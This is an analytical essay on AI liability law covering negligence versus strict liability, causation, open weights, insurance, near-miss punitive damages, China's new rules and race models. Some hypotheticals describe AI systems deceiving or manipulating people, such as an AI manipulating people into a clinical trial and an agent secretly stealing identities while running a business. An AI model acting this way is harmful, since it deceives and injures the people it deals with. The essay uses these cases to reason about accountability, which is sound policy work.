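Claims over chatbots and suicide look more like the drug cases. If 10 in every 100,000 people died by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, a chatbot with 100 million users would have 10,000 such deaths among its users each year. Records of the conversations can help separate strong claims from weak ones, which was never possible with a pill. But they can't prove what the person would have done without the chatbot.

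Under negligence, a victim must also show that the precaution the developer skipped would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody fully understands how a model works. Weil considers this a serious obstacle, and strict liability would remove it.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts would find ways around the difficulty of proving causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a drug case, a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer causation when an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens. Courts often require less proof of causation after seeing strong evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, victims would have less reason to present such evidence, and Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might then become stricter about causation. Judges can also tighten these rules, as they did in the Bendectin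 litigation after *Daubert*.

Publishing a model's weights makes the problem worse. If an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, the victims may never learn which model was used. The developer could face less liability for publishing a dangerous model than for keeping it on its own servers with a record of every use. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law partly corrects this, because a court can find that publishing the weights was careless. Small aircraft are a rough parallel. High prices pushed some buyers toward home-built kits, which often had no large manufacturer to sue.

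For some harms, no liability rule would help. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI-driven election interference, or sue a company because its published research led rivals to release models carelessly.

### Changing a model after release

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers update their models almost weekly. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Cessna had no such control over the 47-year-old plane in one of its lawsuits. Liability for models hosted this way therefore falls on the company that can still fix them, and developers probably won't end up paying, as Cessna did, for decades-old products they no longer control.

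Less reassuringly, medical device makers often waited for a mass lawsuit to end before introducing a new design, apparently because plaintiffs could use the redesign against them. Those lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. AI developers could hardly wait that long, since one that froze its models for even a year would lose most of its customers. A developer might instead include a safety fix in a routine update without announcing it, so users would get the fix but other companies wouldn't learn about the flaw.

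None of these advantages applies to published weights. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the safeguards, and the developer often can't see how people use the model. In this respect a published model is like an old plane, except that the FAA can order owners to repair a plane or stop flying it.

### One supplier and many small businesses

Galasso and Luo named AI as a field where large suppliers might abandon risky markets, as DuPont did with implants. Many small businesses build products on a few companies' models, and few of these businesses could pay for a serious accident. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly adapts a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases. Under a general rule of strict liability, the original developer would have to pay for the misdiagnoses.

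Courts have usually protected suppliers in this position. In 2012, California's Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a non-defective part liable for another company's defective product, partly because it doubted that anyone could insure against every use of the part.

A complete withdrawal like DuPont's is less likely in AI. Implants were about 1/20,000 of DuPont's polymer business, while selling access to models is AI developers' main business. Developers also design the part most likely to fail, so they can respond to liability by making it safer. And when a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off one reckless customer and keep serving the rest.

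It seems more likely that developers would avoid particular uses. Suppose a developer earns $2m a year from software for one rare disease but faces $5m in expected claims from it. If customers won't pay more, the developer will forbid that use, however valuable it is to patients. The implant evidence is a good guide to this danger because DuPont also gave up sales that were tiny for the company but important to patients.

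Contracts might prevent some of these losses. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate how a developer and each business customer share the risk. A developer might accept much more risk for a florist than for a hospital. Having AI systems negotiate would reduce the cost of bargaining with many small buyers, and that cost is one reason similar contracts often failed for implants. It wouldn't solve the other problem, that a small business might go bankrupt. Strangers aren't parties to these contracts, though Ball suggests that the terms could include compensation for them.

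### Losses larger than the developer

Liability works best when the defendant can pay for the whole loss. A 0.1% chance of causing $10tn in harm is an expected loss of $10bn. But a company with $1tn in assets can lose at most $1tn, so its own expected loss is $1bn and it has no financial reason to care about the other $9bn.

How much this weakens the incentive for safety depends on the precaution and on the liability rule. Suppose the company could halve the chance of the disaster. Society would gain $5bn, but under strict liability the company would save only $0.5bn. Under negligence, it would save its entire $1bn if the precaution persuaded a court that it had been careful.

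| Precaution | Value to society | Most the company would spend under strict liability | Most it would spend under negligence | Under negligence, if courts wrongly blame a careful company half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the disaster | $5bn | $0.5bn | $1bn | $0.75bn |
| Cut the damage from $10tn to $2tn | $8bn | $0 | $1bn | $0.5bn |
| Halve the chance with a method that courts don't know about | $5bn | $0.5bn | $0 | $0.25bn |

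The second row is a version of an argument by Ramakrishnan. Under strict liability, a company gains nothing by making a disaster smaller if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. Under negligence, it gains a chance of surviving, which its lawyers can use to argue for more testing.

The third row favors strict liability because negligence mainly rewards precautions that courts know about, and many of the best precautions for AI may not have been invented yet. The row assumes the company already meets the legal standard, so the new method wouldn't change the verdict.

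A company that courts sometimes wrongly blame still benefits somewhat from the new method, because fewer disasters lead to fewer mistaken verdicts. But neither rule gives the company close to the right incentive in any of the three cases.

A company with a market value of $1tn couldn't pay victims $1tn, because its shares would collapse after a catastrophe. Trout also points out that most of an AI start-up's value is in its algorithms, brand and employees, who can leave. In 2025, Trout asked whether developers could pay $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups probably couldn't. Anthropic, then worth about $60bn, has since passed $1tn. But $20bn is 1/500 of the loss in the example.

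Trout cites studies of environmental harm which found that companies took more risks when they couldn't pay for the damage, and that compulsory insurance can help. Those studies can't show how a very large company behaves when the possible harm is more than even that company could pay for.

Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act differently if they had to keep $20bn or $80bn in cash for accidents, because they believe they are in a race that could decide humanity's future. This is only an intuition, but it is plausible, and none of the historical studies covers an industry whose leaders held such beliefs.

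Ramakrishnan warns that after a disaster, a developer facing a ruinous judgment might rush into an even riskier project, because only a huge success could save the company.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes addressing uncollectable losses by making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into joining it, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The developer would pay ordinary damages for their injuries, plus punitive damages for the risk it took by releasing a deceptive system that might have caused a catastrophe in other circumstances.

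In the example above, $9tn of the $10tn loss is beyond the company's means. If there are n near misses for every catastrophe, each must carry punitive damages of

$9tn ÷ n

for the company to face the full expected cost. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, that is $9bn each, which a very large company could pay. With only 10, it is $900bn each, and the first would leave the company unable to pay for the second. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, the government may need to approve models before release.

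Courts would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been. If they couldn't tell whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, the damages could be wrong by a factor of 100. Existing law also normally reserves punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, so a careful developer wouldn't owe them. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the people in the clinical trial suffered $10m of harm, a $9bn award would be 900 times the compensation.

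No historical study tests damages for a disaster that didn't happen, which Weil proposes. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Viscusi found no clear deterrent effect from ordinary punitive damages, and Viscusi and Moore found that research fell where liability costs were very high. Neither result is strong, and neither study examined awards tied to a measured risk. Weil's proposal addresses the problem of limited assets most directly, but it has the least evidence behind it.

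### The nuclear model and insurers

According to Kierans and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an American nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can collect quickly up to that cap, but the damage can exceed it.

Trout wants a version of this for AI catastrophes that injure people other than customers. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer. That would protect suppliers and small business customers from the kind of lawsuits that drove DuPont out of implants.

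Weil objects that a liability cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. A cap does weaken the incentive for prevention. If it were set at $20bn, a 0.1% chance of a $10tn disaster would cost the developer or its insurer an expected $20m, compared with $1bn for the company in the earlier example and $10bn for society.

Trout's scheme therefore has to work mainly through insurers. An insurer that may owe $20bn has a reason to inspect the developer, refuse cover if it is careless, and pay for safety research. It would also worry about smaller disasters. If the chance of a $20bn accident were 2% a year, the expected cost would be $400m, enough to justify serious inspections. Trout expects preventing these accidents to make the worst ones less likely too, to the extent that they share causes.

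Insurers have sometimes worked to reduce the risks they cover. Car insurers jointly funded a research institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes, and nuclear insurers inspect power plants. Trout also cites a study in which drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. But car accidents are common, so insurers can learn from them quickly, which they couldn't do with AI catastrophes.

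Insurers have also made things worse. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information after a breach, because avoiding liability was cheaper than preventing harm. Trout thinks strict liability would reduce this temptation, because companies would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Trout also thinks insurance would work best if a single specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers, covered a few large companies for catastrophes only. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in such proposals but didn't fund the research.

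The historical record gives reason for caution about relying on insurers. They largely stopped covering small aircraft and IUDs when claims became unpredictable, and several have already sought to exclude AI from their coverage. Trout accepts that the necessary insurance won't appear without a legal mandate. For losses beyond what insurers can cover, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk. Unlike the tax on childhood vaccines, this premium would fall for a developer that reduced its risk, if the government could measure the reduction.

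### What developers choose to find out

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule and let victims reach a jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned. But Ramakrishnan also warns that any form of liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers or report them. A test that reveals a risk can later help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm, or that the company knew about the danger and should pay punitive damages. This matters more for AI than for most products because developers hold most of the knowledge about what could go wrong.

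Kierans and colleagues argue the opposite, that thorough documentation protects a responsible company. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

The medical device evidence supports Ramakrishnan more strongly, because injury reports attracted lawsuits when the FDA published them but not when it kept them hidden. It is unknown whether fear of such lawsuits leads companies to test less. The FDA requires device makers to test their riskiest products and report injuries anyway. AI developers have fewer such duties, so the danger Ramakrishnan describes is probably greater for them.

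Strict liability would only partly solve this. A developer that owed damages regardless of fault would have less reason to hide evidence of carelessness, but as much reason as before to hide evidence that its model caused the harm. Plaintiffs would also have less reason to investigate the developer's conduct, although the prospect of punitive damages would still give them some. The Raine family, for example, alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Plaintiffs who didn't need to prove fault might never look for evidence of this kind.

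Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, or that don't hire independent auditors. Similarly, under the 1994 aircraft law, a manufacturer that hid safety information from the FAA loses its protection from lawsuits over old planes. No study has measured whether that exception made manufacturers more open. Ramakrishnan doubts that penalties would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, with independent experts checking the work.

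### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to set and check safety standards. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from tort claims when users misuse its models. The protection wouldn't cover attacks that an agent carried out without being told to. Ball thinks an ordinary government agency would adapt too slowly and that competing private bodies would find better methods.

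The historical case for such a trade is mixed. In Hyperdimensional, Ball notes that many innovative technologies have had limited liability, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and social media. He leaves out nuclear power, which has had capped liability since 1957 but has hardly grown in America for decades. The better evidence is that approvals of high-risk medical devices rose after *Riegel*, and that the vaccine law probably led to more late-stage trials of whooping cough vaccines.

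In both of those cases, however, the regulator was a government agency that could keep a product off the market. A device maker can't swap the FDA for a more lenient regulator, but under Ball's plan a developer could choose among certifiers, which might lower their standards to attract clients. Ball includes safeguards against this, but none of the historical studies shows whether they would work.

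Nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate, according to Kierans and colleagues. Ball's plan would also require good security, but a certifier would judge it in advance, rather than a court after an attack. That would give developers more certainty, but victims would get no compensation from the developer if the certifier had missed something.

If courts usually blame the criminal who misused a model, developers also have little to gain from accepting inspections in exchange for protection from liability. They would have a much stronger reason to accept if the law otherwise made them strictly liable for misuse.

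## Liability and international competition in AI

People who accept that strict liability would make AI safer may still oppose it for fear that American developers would slow down to avoid claims while Chinese developers carried on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar pressure on governments. Countries may have to trade off progress in AI against safety measures that slow it, particularly if they think other countries aren't taking comparable measures.

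The argument against AI liability on grounds of international competition needs four premises. Liability must slow American developers appreciably, and foreign rivals must escape it. The American lead must be short enough for the delay to matter. A rival's lead must also do more harm than liability would prevent.

### Would liability slow American developers?

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that software has driven American growth for two decades largely because its makers rarely pay for the harm it causes. They sell it "as is", under contracts that disclaim liability, and courts have mostly upheld these disclaimers, though they threw out similar ones for physical goods. Ball thinks tort liability could bring the industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". But software also costs almost nothing to copy and deliver, so its growth is weak evidence about the effect of liability.

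In the closest historical case, Galasso and Luo found that American implant makers fell behind foreign rivals largely because suppliers stopped selling to them. The same could happen in AI if chipmakers or cloud companies became liable for what developers do with their equipment, but the proposed catastrophe bill excludes cloud providers.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, companies will still have strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm they cause. This is a good answer to the fear that investment will collapse, but a weaker one to the fear of delay, because a company could invest as much as before and still spend three more months testing each model.

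### Can foreign developers escape it?

Product liability usually depends on where a company sold the product or where the injury happened, not on the company's nationality. If a Chinese developer sells an agent in Ohio and the agent injures someone there, American law will normally apply. Foreign makers of implants and contraceptives have faced American lawsuits on this basis. A strict rule would therefore not by itself favor foreign companies in the American market. Regulators also pursue foreign companies. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

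A foreign developer can still avoid much of the burden of an American strict liability rule, which generally won't cover its sales in Brazil or India. American developers usually face local law in those countries too, but they tend to earn a larger share of their income in America, so the rule would cover more of their business. It could also cover accidents during their testing in America, while a Chinese company's tests take place under Chinese law.

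Winning a case against a foreign company can also be difficult. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let an injured worker sue a British machine maker in New Jersey because the company had not aimed its sales at that state. Even a victim who wins may collect nothing. If a Chinese developer has no assets in America, the victim must rely on a court in China, or in another country where the developer has assets, to enforce the judgment.

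Free downloadable models create the largest gap in liability. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights and an American start-up builds an agent on them. If the agent hurts someone, the victim can sue the start-up, but it may have little money, and the developer may have no customers, staff or property in America. Strict liability for American developers could therefore push some users toward foreign models whose developers are hard to hold liable. Lawmakers could respond by making the companies that host or sell such models liable, much as the European Union's revised directive lets victims claim against importers.

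Some customers will prefer a developer they can sue. Hyperdimensional quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that nobody can deploy powerful AI today unless someone agrees to cover the harm it might do. A hospital, for example, may well pay more for a model whose developer will be able to pay damages.

### How China treats liability for AI

Chinese developers face liability at home too, though mostly under a milder rule than the strict American proposals. China has no general AI law, but on September 7, 2026 its Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on how judges should apply existing law to AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that victims must prove fault unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what the company did to prevent harm, and whether it could have foreseen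 and controlled the risk. This resembles the American negligence standard. The court reasoned that too much liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

Chinese courts had previously disagreed about whether AI services were strictly liable for content that infringed someone's rights or liable only if they were at fault, according to Covington's *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026). The Hangzhou Internet Court required fault in a case where a chatbot invented a campus of a real university and promised the user compensation, Sixth Tone reports. The court ruled that generative AI is not a "product", so strict product liability does not apply (Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*). It also warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

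Strict liability still covers some AI in physical products. Liu (2026) reports in National Business Daily that makers and sellers of defective self-driving cars must pay for the accidents the defects cause. For accidents in cars with driver assistance, they can be liable even when the driver was also at fault, and judges can order them to hand over driving records.

Fault liability can also be costly for developers. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) notes that a company can be liable if it learns its system is producing content that violates someone's rights and doesn't act promptly. Another Chinese court had already held an AI company liable after its system invented criminal accusations, according to a People's Court Daily article (2026) on the drafting of the rules. Members of the committee that reviewed the draft wanted judges to restrain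 developers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

Developers of free open-source software get more protection. Judges may find them not liable if they have disclosed the code's functions and security risks, according to the People's Court Daily's overview of the provisions (2026). That rule is in the part on intellectual property, so it may not cover injuries.

The second premise is therefore partly true. If America adopted strict liability, Chinese developers would face a milder rule on most of their sales at home. If America kept negligence, the two countries' written rules would be fairly similar. The Chinese provisions are only three months old, so it is too early to say how often victims will win.

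### How short is the lead?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In December 2026 the best downloadable models were Chinese but still some months behind the best American models. These comparisons exclude models that developers in either country have not released.

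A delay in releasing a model does not shorten the lead in research by the same amount, because a developer can keep working on the next model while it tests the current one. Even a cut in research may cost less time than it seems. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that beats human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. If a developer reduces the share of its computing power that it spends on research from x₀ to x, the time in months, T, follows from

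2^(T/12) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

Halving research adds only about four months, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime and because doubling it doesn't double the speed of research. A 10% cut adds about 18 days. A 36% cut, which matches the highest estimate of the shortfall in implant patents, adds about two and a half months.

By this formula, even a severe chilling effect would use up less than half of a seven-month lead. But Gan assumes the main inputs, and a drop in patents differs from a drop in computing power. The formula also leaves out the drop in total computing power at a company that lost much of its funding. The third premise is plausible if the lead is near four months and liability cuts research deeply, but otherwise looks doubtful.

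### When only one developer is liable

Suppose two developers, one American and one foreign, can each earn an extra $3bn by rushing a release. Each rushed release adds a 1% chance of $500bn of harm to other people, an expected harm of $5bn. In the table, a liable developer can pay damages in full.

| Who must pay for the harm? | Who rushes? | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | Both | $10bn |
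| Both developers | Neither | $0 |
| Only the American developer | The foreign developer | $5bn |
| Only the American developer, and the rival's gains double the risk it creates | The foreign developer | $10bn |

A liable developer would lose $2bn by rushing, so it waits. If only the American developer is liable, the expected harm still halves, as long as the foreign developer's release becomes no more dangerous. If the foreign developer gained so much business that its release became twice as dangerous, liability would not reduce the expected harm, and if the risk more than doubled, liability would increase it. But the American developer would probably keep many of its customers, because it has only delayed its release.

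The example leaves out what a developer loses by coming second. Suppose a developer loses $4bn of business if it waits while the other rushes. If only the American developer is liable, the foreign one will rush. The American developer then loses $4bn if it waits but only $2bn if it rushes and pays the expected damages, so it rushes too and expected harm stays at $10bn.

The more a developer stands to lose by falling behind, the less liability will slow it down, which is a problem for the competition argument. Liability payments might still weaken a developer in a close race, but that is a different objection and depends on how often the developer has to pay.

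### Models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed an early mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so teams can get ahead by taking less care. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

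Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all n teams choose the same level of safety. If one team takes slightly less care, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

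s = μ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk, while letting both teams see each other's capabilities raises it to 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues left liability out of their model, but it is easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster must pay damages equal to half the value of winning. Solving the model again for two teams, with μ and e equal to 1, gives the following results.

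| Who is liable? | First team's safety | Second team's safety | First team's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both teams | 83% | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| Only the first team | 78% | 67% | 40% | 28% |

When only the first team is liable, it wins less often, but the second team also becomes more careful because it can take fewer risks and still win. The first team's chance of ending up with an AI that works rises from 25% to 31%, and it is slightly better off even after paying damages. The second team's chance rises more, to 40%, so a government whose priority is to stay ahead would still object.

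This result depends on the second team knowing about the rule and trusting that it will slow the first. Some experimental evidence suggests that a rival's position affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. Slowing the leader might therefore make the follower more careful, but the leader might become reckless if it fell behind.

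Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes liability directly and is more pessimistic. Two players race to deploy an AI worth V, which costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the other expects −(1 − π)D. The possible disaster costs both players the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Each player prefers to go first once V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

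If the player that deploys must also pay a private penalty P when the AI is unsafe, the threshold rises to

(I + (1 − π)P)/π.

For example, with a deployment cost of $10bn and a 90% chance of safety, the threshold is about $11bn. A penalty of $100bn raises it to about $22bn. Tan calculates that the penalty, P, would have to equal 2D to make a player count the losses on both sides, and accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe. Smaller penalties still help, but a country that thinks it would lose its independence by coming second might pay them and deploy anyway.

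Tan's conclusion that the size of the disaster doesn't matter depends on a strong assumption, that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI if the first player waits. If waiting gave both players time to make their systems safer, the size of the disaster would matter. Tan's penalty also differs from ordinary liability because a developer would deposit money in advance and lose it for deploying without a safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

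*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which the risk of disaster grows as the technology advances. While the risk is low, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once the risk is high, each is willing to stop, but only if the other stops too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, they may race until disaster occurs. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if everyone did. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to America and China.

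Gan estimates how the risk of catastrophe changes depending on whether a limit binds every lab. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when three labs race and about 4% under a common rule. When one lab slows down alone, the others slow only partly, and the risk falls much less. The 75% is an assumption, and the estimates don't directly measure the effect of liability. But an American liability law would bind all the leading American developers at once, so it should achieve more than one company's promise to slow down.

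### Would a rival's lead be worse?

The fourth premise is partly a judgment about politics and war, and the economic evidence can't settle it. In the two-developer example, making only the American developer liable prevents $5bn of expected harm. If liability also raised the chance of losing the lead by 2 percentage points, it would be worthwhile only if losing the lead cost less than $250bn. Someone who expects the leader in AI to dominate the world militarily will put the cost far higher than that, while someone who expects the lead to change hands several times will put it lower.

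Developers may also overrate their own safety. Tan shows that a player who thinks its AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth

D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety).

If a disaster would cost $500bn and a developer thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being safe but its rival's has only an 80% chance, it will calculate that beating the rival reduces the expected loss by $50bn. The rival may believe the opposite and rush for the same reason, and at most one of them can be right. A developer's confidence that it is the safer one is therefore poor evidence for exempting it from liability, especially since an exemption would weaken one of its reasons to be safe.

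### Frazier, Weil and the moratorium on state laws

American developers also complain that the states will each write different rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws in a large budget bill. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained the provision to the public. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, also defended it in an article, and Weil replied to that article in June.

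According to Weil, Frazier argued that conflicting state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that judges and state governments lacked the expertise to enforce such rules consistently. Frazier also thought it was too early to rely on existing tort law while norms about AI were still forming. *Who Regulates AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, features an interview with Frazier and connects the issue to China: "Fragmentation at home means losing ground abroad." The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in the outcome.

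Weil used the point about expertise to argue for liability, since governments that know little about AI risks will also write poor safety rules. Under liability, people don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. If AI proves safe, developers will owe little.

Weil also argued that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem entirely, because it gives companies no list of requirements that could differ between states. This is mostly right about compliance, but costs could still vary because states could differ on which harms count, who pays and how large punitive damages can be. However, a small state's rule mostly covers harm to people in that state. Rhode Island has about 0.3% of the American population, so if a model caused $1bn of harm spread evenly across the country, about $3m of it would be in Rhode Island.

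Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it secretly steals people's identities. The developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen this. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking, so courts would presume that the AI had the intention they would infer if a person had acted similarly, though the developer could try to rebut this.

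The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, but the disagreement continued. In September, Frazier testified at a House subcommittee hearing on whether America needed a national AI strategy (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). Weil accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules. A single national rule would address the complaint about conflicting state laws even if it imposed strict liability, so that complaint is a better argument for uniform liability than for no liability.

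### Smaller firms

Strict liability could be hardest on small companies. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that start-ups and nonprofits can't afford the lawyers and insurance that large companies can, so liability would leave a few dominant firms in control of AI. The implant industry offers some evidence for this, because its six largest patent holders suffered the least after 1990.

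How far this applies depends on who is liable. The catastrophe bill's computing threshold would exclude most start-ups, but a small company that develops AI agents could face more risk from the CLAIM Act.

The burden on start-ups harms competition at home, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about China. If liability favored the largest American developers, it would favor the companies that hold most of the American lead. Armstrong and colleagues, like Gan, find that races usually become more dangerous as more teams join. Having fewer developers could therefore reduce the risk of disaster, but customers would probably face higher prices and less choice.
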